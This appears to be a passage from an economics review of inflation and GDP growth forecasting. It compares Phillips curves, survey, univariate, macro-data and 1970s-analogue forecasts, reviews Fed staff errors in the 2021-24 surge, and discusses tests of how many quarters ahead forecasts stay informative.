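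The glide path has the same structure as the trend-and-noise forecast, but it uses the survey's long-run value instead of an estimated trend and has a better starting point for the first few quarters. It is simple to calculate, but the two survey numbers contain a lot of human judgement and current information, so it does not rely only on past inflation as a naive forecast would. Since this mechanical path does about as well as the full survey, those two numbers seem to contain most of what professionals know about inflation, and the professionals' judgement about the quarters in between adds little.

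In a January 2018 memo, later made public (Federal Reserve, 2024), Federal Reserve staff measured past forecast errors with a simple model from Faust and Wright that leaves out economic drivers. They described the model as "historically effective" but noted that the errors of such models had been sizeable.

Even survey forecasts are only modestly more accurate than a naive forecast. Bargman, Medda and Sharma (2026) note in *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* that in Faust and Wright's results, the surveys' RMSE was less than 20 per cent below the naive forecast's at horizons from the current quarter to four quarters ahead.

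### Thousands of Phillips curves

A single Phillips curve can forecast badly because the researcher picked the wrong variables, or forecast well by luck because the researcher tried many versions. Bargman and colleagues therefore test 3,968 specifications. Each combines one measure of activity or slack with a selection of other predictors, such as inflation expectations, oil prices, financial conditions and interest rates. They forecast quarterly core PCE inflation one to eight quarters after the latest data. They estimate the equations on data from 1983 onward and use real-time vintages where these exist. The first forecasts date from 1999, though some specifications start as late as 2011, and the data end in early 2025.

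Each specification has two main forms. The traditional form regresses future inflation on the predictors, with separate lag coefficients for each. The other treats the predictors as imperfect measures of one hidden variable, the general pressure on prices, so it combines them into a single index with one pattern of lags. With three predictors and eight lags, the index form has 12 coefficients instead of 25, which makes it less prone to fitting noise.

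The benchmarks were seven univariate forecasts, including autoregressions, a rolling average and a moving-average model of the change in inflation. That last model is equivalent to the trend-and-noise model with fixed variances. This table gives the share of specifications that were more accurate than all seven.

| Quarters ahead | Traditional Phillips curve | Single hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
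| 6 | 2% | 12% |
| 7 | 0% | 27% |
| 8 | 4% | 45% |

A traditional Phillips curve with randomly chosen variables had almost no chance of giving the best forecast at the horizons that matter most for monetary policy. The hidden-variable version did much better, and at eight quarters it beat all the simple forecasts nearly half the time.

The gains were mostly small, and none of the improvements over the moving-average model was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Even at the lenient 25 per cent level, at most about 3 per cent of specifications passed, and a similar share reduced the mean squared error by 10 per cent or more. The 45 per cent figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 3,968 specifications share many of the same variables and all forecast the same stretch of history. The period from 1999 to early 2025 contains only about thirteen non-overlapping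 eight-quarter periods.

The best specification at each horizon cut the mean squared error by 10 to 20 per cent. But Bargman and colleagues picked these specifications from thousands of candidates after seeing how they performed, and a forecaster in 1999 could not have known which to choose. The chosen specifications did reasonably well in the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023 but much less consistently in other years, so a few unusual quarters may account for much of their advantage.

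## The inflation surge of 2021 to 2024

From the mid-1980s to 2019, US inflation usually changed slowly enough that last year's rate was a fair guide to next year's. In 2021 it rose to levels last seen in the early 1980s, and by 2024 it had fallen most of the way back. Changes this large are especially hard to forecast by carrying past inflation forward, but nearly everyone who used richer methods also failed to predict the surge.

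### The size of the misses

The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (Gourio and Sarma, 2025) compares forecasts by Federal Reserve policymakers, professional forecasters and households. Each quarter, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) publishes its policymakers' projections for inflation from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next. A projection for "next year" therefore ends four to seven quarters after they make it. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points and leaves out forecasts for 2020 made before the pandemic.

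| Forecaster | Target | Forecasts made before the pandemic | Forecasts made from spring 2020 to end of 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC median | Core PCE, next year | 0.28 | 1.39 | 5.0 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Core PCE, next year | 0.34 | 1.54 | 4.5 |
| FOMC median | Core PCE, year after next | 0.38 | 1.31 | 3.4 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Core PCE, year after next | 0.39 | 1.40 | 3.6 |
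| Blue Chip economists | CPI, next 12 months | 0.70 | 2.57 | 3.7 |
| Households, Michigan survey | CPI, next 12 months | 1.22 | 2.18 | 1.8 |
| Households, New York Fed survey | CPI, next 12 months | 1.83 | 2.55 | 1.4 |

In December 2020 the median policymaker expected core inflation of 1.8 per cent in 2021 and 1.9 per cent in 2022. Actual core inflation was 4.5 and 4.7 per cent. The policymakers were slightly more accurate than professional forecasters, but they publish later in each quarter and so have more data.

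Households forecast inflation much less accurately than professionals before the pandemic, but about as well or better afterwards. The Michigan households had a smaller error than the Blue Chip economists, 2.48 points against 3.01, even after Gourio and Sarma subtracted each group's average pre-pandemic error. This adjustment matters because households nearly always expect more inflation than professionals do, which could by itself have made them more accurate when inflation rose. Households may have done well partly because they extrapolate. The median answer in the New York Fed survey followed actual inflation with a lag of almost exactly a year, which makes it close to an Atkeson-Ohanian forecast. But extrapolation does not explain why households' expectations started rising in early 2020, before inflation did.

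### What Federal Reserve staff changed

*Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* (Peneva, Rudd and Villar, 2025) describes how the staff's forecast, the Tealbook, went wrong. Before the pandemic, the staff relied on judgement and a Phillips curve in which slack had a small effect and inflation always returned to a fixed trend. In March 2021 they correctly expected a boom. They forecast GDP growth of 6.5 per cent that year and unemployment below 3 per cent by the end of 2022. Even so, they expected core inflation of only 2.2 per cent in 2021 and about 2 per cent in the next two years.

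The staff raised their 2021 inflation forecast to 3.1 per cent in July and 4.0 per cent in October, but inflation for the year was about 4.6 per cent. In July, they treated the acceleration since March as temporary because cars and travel-related services accounted for more than 70 per cent of it. They kept underpredicting inflation until late 2022.

A forecast from a Phillips curve can fail because the forecaster gets unemployment or energy prices wrong, or because the equation itself is wrong. To separate these causes, Peneva and her co-authors took an equation estimated on data from 1988 to 2019 and put in the actual paths of the unemployment gap, import prices and energy prices. It still predicted only a small part of the rise in core inflation. Replacing the unemployment gap with the ratio of job vacancies to unemployed workers raised the prediction by just 0.15 points in 2021 and 0.45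 in 2022.

For the euro area, by contrast, Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic (2025), in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, attribute about 70 per cent of the projection error to unexpected energy and food prices. By the end of 2022, the December 2021 projections were off by 8 percentage points. The two results are not directly comparable, because only the euro-area figure includes the direct effect of energy and food prices. Still, better forecasts of commodity prices would probably have helped the European Central Bank much more than the Fed.

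The Fed's staff made several changes during the surge:

- They tracked shipping costs, port congestion, delivery times and factory closures, and used them to judge how long shortages would last.
- They assumed that inflation their equation could not explain would fade slowly, and that prices would not fall back once shortages ended.
- From late 2021 they let unexplained wage growth feed into prices.
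- From December 2021 they let the trend respond to actual inflation, which added about half a point to the forecast at its peak. They returned to a fixed trend at the end of 2023, at 2.0 per cent instead of 1.7.
- They built the medium-term forecast up from goods, housing and other services. For housing they used a model of market rents, which lead the official measure.

Most of these changes make the forecast more persistent, which brought the staff's approach somewhat closer to the simple rules. Peneva and colleagues say the new methods helped over time, but they cannot tell how much each contributed.

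The fixed trend also produced a successful forecast. In July 2022 the staff forecast that overall PCE inflation would fall 4.9 percentage points from its June peak by the end of 2024, while unemployment rose only 0.8 points. Inflation fell about 4.5 points and unemployment rose 0.5. A no-change forecast made that month would have missed the whole decline.

### Why persistence fails twice

Gourio and Sarma did not include the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast, but it can be roughly compared with the FOMC's published projections. In the table, each year's core inflation is the forecast for the next year, starting from 1.4 per cent in 2020.

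| Forecast made | Year forecast | FOMC median | Latest year carried forward | Outcome | FOMC error | Carry-forward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 2021 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| December 2020 | 2022 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| December 2021 | 2022 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| December 2021 | 2023 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The simple rule did worse than the committee while inflation was rising, far better for 2022, when inflation stayed high, and worse again for 2023. The third row makes the rule look better than it should, because it uses a full fourth-quarter figure that nobody had in December 2021. But even the 3.5 per cent that Fed staff had estimated for the year to June 2021 would have been closer to the 2022 outcome than the committee's forecast of 2.7 per cent.

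How a no-change forecast compares with a constant one over an inflation surge depends on the horizon. Suppose inflation is 2 per cent, jumps to 6 per cent for D quarters and then returns to 2. A no-change forecast made h quarters ahead, with h no longer than D, is 4 points too low for the first h quarters of the surge. It is then 4 points too high for the h quarters after the surge ends, because it is still based on peak inflation, so it is wrong for 2h quarters in total. A constant forecast of 2 per cent is 4 points too low for the D quarters of the surge and right the rest of the time.

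The no-change forecast is therefore better only when the horizon h is less than half the surge's length D. In a two-year surge, the constant forecast has eight bad quarters at any horizon, while the no-change forecast has two at a one-quarter horizon, eight at four quarters and sixteen at eight quarters. A comparison that ends before inflation falls includes only half of the no-change forecast's errors. Real surges build up and fade more gradually, but such a comparison would still leave out the errors made as inflation falls.

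### Univariate and macro-data forecasts in the United Kingdom

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, using UK consumer prices. Each forecast is for inflation in a single month, from 1 to 24 months after the latest data.

Their univariate forecast uses only past inflation. Each month they re-estimate a family of seasonal time-series models on the last ten years of data and choose the one with the smallest errors over the previous four years. The candidates include a 12-month average in the style of Atkeson and Ohanian and an equivalent of the trend-and-noise model with fixed variances. Their macro forecast applies gradient-boosted trees, a machine learning method that adds up many small decision trees, to 36 monthly series such as wages, rents, exchange rates, energy prices and interest rates. They tune it in the same way.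 They chose series that are rarely revised or that could be reconstructed as first published.

The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points of monthly inflation, for 2015 to 2019 and for January 2020 to November 2024.

| Months ahead | Univariate, 2015–2019 | Macro, 2015–2019 | Univariate, 2020–2024 | Macro, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
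| 12 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 21 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 24 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Before 2020 the macro forecast was less accurate at all 24 horizons, by at least 5 per cent and typically by about 16 per cent. After 2020 it was more accurate at 19 of them. Its average gain across all 24 horizons was 10.5 per cent, but most of that came from forecasts 21 to 24 months ahead, where it cut the error by 29 to 42 per cent. At 12 months, the horizon closest to the one Atkeson and Ohanian tested, it was still 9.9 per cent less accurate.

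The macro forecast's error hardly changed between 18 and 24 months, but the univariate forecast's error jumped from 0.47 to 0.65 between 20 and 21 months. At the 12-month horizon, neither forecast anticipated the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022, and the macro forecast stayed flat throughout. At the longest horizons, the univariate forecast then overshot badly in 2023 and 2024, while the macro forecast did not. In this second half of the stylised surge, the macro forecast gained mainly by not projecting the peak forward.

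It is therefore unclear how much the 36 series contributed. A constant forecast with a seasonal pattern would also have avoided the overshoot, but Chen and colleagues did not include one as a separate benchmark. The result is good evidence against extrapolating high inflation two years ahead, but weaker evidence that wages, rents and exchange rates helped to predict the decline.

They also built a forecast from about 90,000 individual price quotes a month, which they summarised by how many prices changed in each category and by how much. It followed the same pattern and was less accurate than the univariate forecast at every horizon before 2020, but more accurate at 23 of 24 afterwards.

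A "scan test" checks whether such gains could be due to chance. It searches every stretch of 6 to 12 months, at every horizon, for the one where a forecast most outperforms its rival, then simulates how large that best gain would be by luck. The p-value for the macro forecast against the univariate one was 0.037, and a version using the whole period from 2007 gave 0.024. Both calculations assume that the gap between the two forecasts' errors is independent from month to month, because a preliminary test did not reject this. That seems optimistic for overlapping forecasts made two years ahead, so the true p-values may well be higher.

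### Borrowing from the 1970s

The univariate model failed at the start of the surge because nothing in its recent data resembled what came next. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) asked whether a forecaster could have done better by looking at older data. Using only data up to December 2020, he forecast US CPI inflation for each month of 2021. The actual annualised rate averaged 6.9 per cent that year.

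He starts with an ARMA(1,1) model estimated on data from 1960 onwards. The latest observation soon loses its influence, so the forecast settles at the model's long-run average, which is the intercept divided by one minus the persistence coefficient, or 0.49/(1 − 0.86) = 3.5 per cent. That average mostly reflects decades of low inflation.

Stevanović tried two ways of using the 1970s in the forecasts. The first, intercept correction, takes the errors the same kind of model would have made in an earlier episode and adds them to the new forecast month by month. The second, re-estimation, fits the model again, either using only data from 1973 to 1980 or giving more weight to past months when oil prices were growing about as fast as in December 2020.

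The last column of the table averages the absolute misses over the twelve months, calculated from his monthly figures.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021, % | Mean absolute monthly error, points |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1), 1960–2020 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model that switches between low- and high-inflation regimes | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Average of five machine learning methods, about 128 series | 3.0 | 4.2 |
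| Intercept correction from 1978–79 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Intercept correction averaged over 1973–80 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Weighted by oil price growth | 7.8 | 1.9 |

More flexible models did no better than the plain ARMA. The regime-switching model assigned almost no probability to high inflation because recent inflation had been low, and the drifting autoregression adapted to the weak prices of 2020 just before they reversed. Using machine learning with many more predictors also made no difference. Stevanović concludes that the choice of sample mattered more than the choice of model.

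The 1970s corrections clearly improved forecasts of the annual average. But the most striking forecast, 6.8 per cent against an actual 6.9, was that close largely because its monthly errors cancelled out. Month by month, it was off by 2.8 points, only about a fifth less than the uncorrected model's error.

The evaluation also stops in December 2021, before inflation fell. The model re-estimated on 1973 to 1980 implies a long-run average of about 8 per cent, and the oil-weighted version implies about 14 per cent. If the evaluation had continued, both would have kept predicting rising inflation through 2022 and beyond, and would have overshot by more than a no-change forecast.

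Choosing the right episode is harder. Stevanović points to signs visible in December 2020, including supply-chain strain, recovering oil prices and loose monetary policy. The oil-weighted version was meant to make the choice less subjective, but its results were uneven. For core CPI, it forecast 2.2 per cent inflation, the same as the unadjusted model, but actual inflation was 5.3 per cent.

Results also varied with the reference period, and 34 of 56 alternative windows gave an average between 5.5 and 8.5 per cent. A similar exercise for 1979 came within half a percentage point of the outcome. But both tests cover years when inflation surged. Fed staff found little pass-through from commodity prices to core inflation after the 1980s, so a forecaster who used the 1970s as the reference period whenever oil prices rose would probably have wrongly predicted several surges. Stevanović concedes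 that the method worked because 2021 resembled the 1970s.

He suggests that people's memories may work in a similar way. In February 2021 the median respondent over 60 in the New York Fed's survey expected inflation of 4.0 per cent, compared with 3.0 among those under 40, and the gap grew to nearly 2 points by the middle of the year. Before the pandemic it was usually only about half a point.

Stevanović then asked two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, to forecast 2021 inflation as an economist who had either worked through the 1970s or started in the mid-2000s. With data to the end of 2020, the "experienced" economist predicted 3.9 per cent on average and the "young" one 2.4 per cent. Both models had learned from text written after 2021, so these numbers are weak evidence of forecasting ability. The gap between the roles is informative only if that hindsight affected both equally. This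 is hard to verify, because the "experienced" prompt mentions the oil embargo and stagflation, which often come up in later writing about 2021.

### How much one episode can show

The post-2020 window in the UK comparison has 59 months, enough for only two non-overlapping 24-month forecasts. Even that may overstate the evidence, because inflation rose and fell only once in that window. The errors at neighbouring horizons mostly reflect that same rise and fall, so winning at 19 of 24 horizons is much weaker evidence than 19 independent wins would be.

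The same problem affects explanations of the surge. Shortages, vacancies, government spending and energy prices all moved sharply within about two years. Peneva and colleagues warn that a model that focuses on one of these factors without accounting for the others will probably overstate that factor's effect. They also warn that a supply measure whose estimated effect comes mainly from the pandemic may be of little use outside that period.

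Forecasters can combine methods when they cannot tell in advance when persistence will fail. Chen and colleagues averaged their univariate, macro and price-quote forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently been more accurate. Before 2020, the combination was on average 1.2 per cent less accurate than the univariate forecast. After 2020, it was more accurate than the univariate forecast at every horizon, by 16 per cent on average.

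Learning from recent errors can explain only part of the gain at long horizons, because the accuracy of a 24-month forecast is not known until two years after it is made. To allow for this delay, the weighting formula moves the weights at that horizon 38 per cent of the way toward an equal split. Much of the long-horizon gain may therefore come from never relying entirely on the univariate forecast.

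## GDP growth: how many quarters ahead forecasts carry information

Quarterly GDP growth is much less persistent than inflation, so beyond a quarter or two the simple forecast to beat is the historical average of growth. Professional forecasts for large rich economies usually beat that average for the current quarter and the next one or two. Richer methods improve on simple ones mostly during recessions, which are hard to recognise while they are happening.

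### The content horizon

John Galbraith's *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* measures how far ahead forecasts carry information, a limit he calls the "content horizon". He calls the predictive R² "forecast content". Estimation error can push forecast content below zero even when the variable is slightly predictable, so the content horizon depends partly on how precisely a forecaster can estimate the model.

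Weather forecasters know fairly well how far ahead they can forecast. The public usually gets daily temperature forecasts for at most seven days ahead, and meteorologists work with about ten, according to Galbraith and Tkacz's *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* (2007). Economists have no such convention. Many of the published studies that Galbraith and Tkacz examined gave forecasts well beyond their estimate of the content horizon for the same variable. These forecasts can be harmless if they stay close to the historical average, but readers may think they carry more information than that average.

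Adding more data does not seem to make forecasts of GDP growth useful much further ahead. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* applied factor models to output and investment growth. The models improved accuracy at short horizons, but there was no evidence that they extended the longest useful horizon.

### Testing whether a forecast is informative

A forecast can beat the mean by luck, so estimating how far ahead forecasts are informative requires a statistical test. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) developed two tests that use only the forecasts and the outcomes, so they work for surveys as well as models.

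Their variance test compares a forecast's squared errors with the variation of the outcomes around their own average. The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test works badly for this comparison. When nothing is predictable, a sensible model also forecasts roughly the mean, so the two forecasts almost coincide and the test statistic no longer follows a normal distribution. To see what replaces it, suppose the forecast is exactly the true long-run mean μ, and let ȳ be the average of the n outcomes in the test period. Then

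Σ(y − μ)² − Σ(y − ȳ)² = n(ȳ − μ)²

The right-hand side is never negative, because no constant fits the outcomes better than their own average. Dividing it by the variance of y, adjusted for correlation between quarters, gives the square of a standard normal variable in large samples, which falls below 0.004 only 5 per cent of the time. An uninformative forecast should therefore have slightly larger squared errors than ȳ, so the test classes a forecast as informative if its squared errors are smaller than those of ȳ or almost exactly equal to them.

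Their regression test fits a line through the outcomes and the forecasts:

y(t+h) = β₀ + β₁·f(t,h) + error

The forecast is informative if β₁ is significantly above zero. This standard is more lenient than the variance test, because a forecast that is always too high by the same amount can still have β₁ = 1. That forecast would fail the variance test if the bias were large enough, but a user who knew about the bias could correct it.

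To find how far ahead forecasts carry information, Breitung and Knüppel test successively longer horizons and stop when the test first fails to detect any. They checked the procedure on simulated data. In one case only the next quarter was predictable, with a predictive R² of 0.07. With 50 forecasts, the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test detected this predictability in 12 per cent of simulations, the regression test in 61 per cent and the variance test in 71 per cent. However, the variance test also detected information where there was none in 12 or 13 per cent of simulations, although the intended rate was 5 per cent. The regression test did so in 3 or 4 per cent, which makes it the safer guide in small samples.

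Another simulation used an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.42, the value estimated for US GDP growth from 1996 to 2016. In theory such a series is predictable at every horizon, but the predictive R² of the best forecast is 0.18 one quarter ahead and only 0.03 two quarters ahead. Both tests most often estimated a limit of one quarter. An estimated limit of one or two quarters therefore means only that any predictability beyond it is too weak to detect with 50 or 100 forecasts.

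### Results for the G7 and the euro area

Breitung and Knüppel applied both tests to forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that polls professional forecasters. They took the average forecast for each economy, made late in each quarter from 1996 to early 2016, and compared it with the second published GDP growth figure. Each horizon has at most 79 forecasts. The table shows the longest informative horizon in quarters after the current one, so 0 means that only the nowcast was informative and −1 means that no forecast was.

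| Variable and test | US | Euro area | Japan | Germany | UK | Italy | Canada | France | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, quarterly: variance test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| GDP growth, quarterly: regression test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Consumption growth, quarterly: variance test | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Consumption growth, quarterly: regression test | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
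| Inflation, year on year: variance test | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Inflation, year on year: regression test | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The two tests mostly agree that GDP growth forecasts carry information one to three quarters ahead. The regression test gives longer horizons for Italy and France, probably because the forecasts for those countries were biased but still moved in the right direction. The tests differ more for consumption, where Breitung and Knüppel also suspect bias.

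The figures for Japan and the UK leave out periods affected by large changes in value-added tax (VAT). Governments announce these changes well in advance, and the changes affect both prices and the timing of purchases. When Breitung and Knüppel included these periods, forecasts of Japanese inflation and of consumption in both countries were informative at least six quarters ahead, evidently because forecasters knew about the tax changes in advance.

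The average ȳ is a demanding benchmark because nobody can know a period's average until the period ends. In the journal version of *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2021) added tests against the average a forecaster could have calculated at the time. They still concluded that the Consensus forecasts were barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

### Why other studies find one, four or six quarters

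Earlier estimates of how many quarters ahead GDP growth forecasts are informative differ, probably mostly because the studies forecast different measures of growth. According to Breitung and Knüppel's summary, Galbraith and Tkacz found that forecasts of quarter-on-quarter growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of year-on-year growth were informative for about four, and Isiklar and Lahiri found that forecasts of growth between calendar years were informative for about six.

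Suppose quarterly growth is pure noise, with the same variance every quarter and no link between quarters. The best forecast of next quarter's growth is then its average. Year-on-year growth is approximately the sum of four quarterly rates. For a forecast one quarter ahead, three of those four are already known, so a forecaster who uses the average for the missing quarter explains 75% of the variance in year-on-year growth. The share falls to 50% two quarters ahead, 25% three quarters ahead and zero four quarters ahead.

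Growth from one calendar year's average to the next depends on growth in seven quarters. Growth in the first quarter of the new year raises the level of GDP in all four quarters of that year, so it has a weight of 1. Growth in the second quarter raises only three of them and has a weight of 3/4. Growth in the last quarter of the old year also has a weight of 3/4, because it raises the old year's average as well. The seven weights are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and each quarter's share of the variance is proportional to its squared weight. The table gives the predictive R² that results from adding up known quarters, with no forecasting skill.

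| Quarters from latest data to end of target period | Quarter-on-quarter growth | Year-on-year growth | Calendar-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The informative horizons are zero, three and six quarters, although growth is equally unpredictable in all three columns. If forecasters could also predict growth one quarter ahead, the horizons would be one, four and seven, though the gain at seven would be far too small to detect. These horizons are very close to the published estimates of one, four and six, so the three studies may well be consistent about how predictable GDP growth is.

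The same arithmetic weakens the inflation results in the previous table, because Consensus forecasts of inflation are for year-on-year rates. Breitung and Knüppel point out that forecasts made by someone who already knows the current quarter's inflation must be informative for at least three quarters after it. Their median estimate is exactly three, so the apparently longer horizon for inflation is not evidence that forecasters predict it better than GDP growth.

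Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, studied Consensus forecasts of calendar-year GDP growth in 18 countries from 1989 to 2004. Forecasters made their first prediction 24 months before the end of the target year and revised it every month. The forecasts hardly moved for the first six months, and in most countries they started in a narrow band, often between 2 and 3 per cent. Isiklar and Lahiri concluded that forecasts had little value more than 18 months ahead, which is about when the first of the seven quarters that determine calendar-year growth becomes known. The forecasts improved fastest around 13 months before the end of the year. No data exist at that point for the quarter with the most weight, so forecasters were probably also drawing on some persistence in growth and on early indicators.

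Isiklar and Lahiri's main benchmark was a no-change forecast, which repeats growth from the year before the target year. At 24 months, the survey beat it in only a few countries (seven according to the paper's abstract, four according to its text). The survey's RMSE was 1.45 times that of the no-change forecast for Portugal, 1.41 times for Ireland and 1.39 times for the Netherlands. At 12 months, the survey was better everywhere except Ireland and Portugal. But the 24-month comparison is unfair to the forecasters, because the year before the target year had only just begun when they made their forecasts. The survey beat two other benchmarks, growth two years before the target year and average growth over ten years, in most cases at every horizon.

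### Expansions and recessions

Forecast accuracy differs greatly between expansions and recessions, and averages over many years hide this. Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, compared a range of models and professional forecasts of US output growth in real time, using an AR(2) of GDP growth as the benchmark. Simple autoregressions were the most accurate models in expansions, although a DSGE model and a VAR with financial variables did relatively well. Output was much harder to forecast in recessions, and most models did poorly. The best was an autoregression that included a recession signal from a factor model in which the economy can switch between expansion and recession.

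Garciga and Knotek (2017), in the Cleveland Fed study *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, report that in recessions the RMSE of Chauvet and Potter's model was 0.575 times the AR(2)'s one step ahead and 0.583 times two steps ahead. Chauvet and Potter made their forecasts at the start of each quarter, when the latest full GDP release was for two quarters earlier, so one step ahead was the quarter that had just ended and two steps ahead was the quarter that had just begun. The result shows that monthly data can reveal a recession that is already under way, but it does not bear on forecasts a year ahead.

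Garciga and Knotek tested whether six alternatives to GDP from the US national accounts, including consumer spending and total domestic purchases without inventories, could help forecast growth. GDP includes items such as inventories and foreign trade, which can swing sharply from one quarter to the next. Leaving them out might give a clearer view of where growth is heading, much as economists leave out food and energy to judge inflation. They used each alternative in 13 simple forecasting equations, ranging from carrying the latest growth rate forward to small VARs.

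They used real-time data for 1992 to 2016 and scored the forecasts against the third published estimate. Of the 100 quarters, 11 were in recessions. The table shows some of their results for consumer spending forecasts made in the middle of each quarter. The last three columns are RMSEs relative to the AR(2).

| Period | Quarter forecast | AR(2), RMSE in points | Latest consumption growth carried forward | VAR of GDP and consumption, two lags | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
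|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Current | 2.16 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| All | Next | 2.26 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| All | Two ahead | 2.29 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Expansions | Current | 1.86 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Expansions | Next | 1.85 | 1.28 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Expansions | Two ahead | 1.80 | 1.31 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Recessions | Current | 3.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Recessions | Next | 4.33 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
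| Recessions | Two ahead | 4.60 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Over the whole period, the VAR's advantage over the AR(2) shrank from 5 per cent for the current quarter to 2 per cent two quarters ahead. Three quarters ahead, Garciga and Knotek found essentially no gain from any of their alternatives. The survey's advantage also shrank, from 18 per cent to 3 per cent. The AR(2)'s RMSE rose only from 2.16 to 2.29 points, which suggests that even its forecast for the current quarter was not far from the mean forecast.

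Few of these gains are statistically significant. Across 78 combinations of variable and equation at three horizons, only six improvements on the AR(2) were significant at the 10 per cent level in the Diebold-Mariano test, and four of those came from nearly identical equations for domestic purchases.

Recessions made up 11 per cent of the quarters but contributed about a third of the AR(2)'s squared error in forecasts of the current quarter and nearly half in forecasts two quarters ahead. A model can therefore win the overall comparison by forecasting well in 11 quarters, which came from only two recessions. The VAR did so despite being slightly less accurate than the AR(2) in expansions at the first two horizons.

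In recessions, the consumption rule, which repeats the latest growth of consumer spending, cut the error for the current quarter by 39 per cent, because it carried the weakness forward while the AR(2)'s forecasts returned toward normal growth. In expansions, the same rule raised the error by 24 per cent. A forecaster who knew whether the economy was in recession could switch between the rule and the AR(2), but the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates US recessions, usually announces their start and end about a year late.

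Publication delays can also determine whether a variable is useful. Gross domestic income measures the same output as GDP but adds up incomes instead of spending. When forecasters had GDP and income data for the same quarters, most equations using income beat the AR(2) by about 3 to 5 per cent for the just-ended quarter. In the middle of the next month, when income data lagged GDP by a quarter, the gain disappeared.

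### Forecasts that use recession risk

Since recessions matter so much, forecasters could try to predict them directly. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, do this with one financial variable, the gap between ten-year and three-month US Treasury interest rates. This gap tends to shrink or turn negative before recessions. They forecast in two steps:

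1. They estimate the probability of a recession h quarters ahead as P(t,h) = Φ(c₀ + c₁·gap(t)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.
2. They add that probability to a direct autoregression: y(t+h) = a + b·y(t) + d·P(t,h) + error, where d should be negative.

When the gap is wide, the probability of a recession is close to zero and the forecast is nearly an ordinary AR(1). The forecast falls as the gap narrows. Because the probability is a curved function of the gap, a small change in the gap affects the forecast much more when a recession is already fairly likely.

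They tested the method on real-time data from late 1981 to 2015, with horizon 1 as the current quarter. At horizon 4, three quarters after the current one, its RMSE was 0.93 times that of a plain AR(1) over the whole period, a difference significant at the 5 per cent level, and 0.85 times in recessions. It also beat a regression that used the interest rate gap directly, with a relative RMSE of 0.94. Interest rates therefore seem to give some information at a horizon where Garciga and Knotek's spending data no longer helped. But the gain is small, with a predictive R² of only around 0.13 if the AR(1) is about as accurate as the mean forecast at this horizon.

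The gain also depends on which GDP figures the forecasts are scored against. Kotchoni and Stevanovic find it when they use the final, revised data. Against the first published figures, the plain AR(1) was more accurate at every horizon over the whole period.

The 1981 to 2015 test has only 16 recession quarters, so the 15 per cent gain in recessions is an imprecise estimate. The estimated probabilities also peaked a few times when no recession followed. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, the method lowered its growth forecasts early, but actual growth was still far below them.

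For such cases, Kotchoni and Stevanovic also calculate a pessimistic forecast, the growth they would expect if a recession occurred at the chosen horizon. Actual growth in late 2008 and early 2009 was closer to this forecast than to their central one. A central bank could use the pessimistic forecast to judge how bad a downturn might be, even when a downturn is too unlikely to move the central forecast much.

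## The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts and structural models

The Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts and DSGE models are among the richest forecasting systems tested. Between 1992 and 2006 the two were about equally accurate beyond the current quarter, and neither predicted much of the variation in inflation or GDP growth. Economists disagree about whether the forecasts failed or there was little to predict in such a calm period.

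### The Smets-Wouters model

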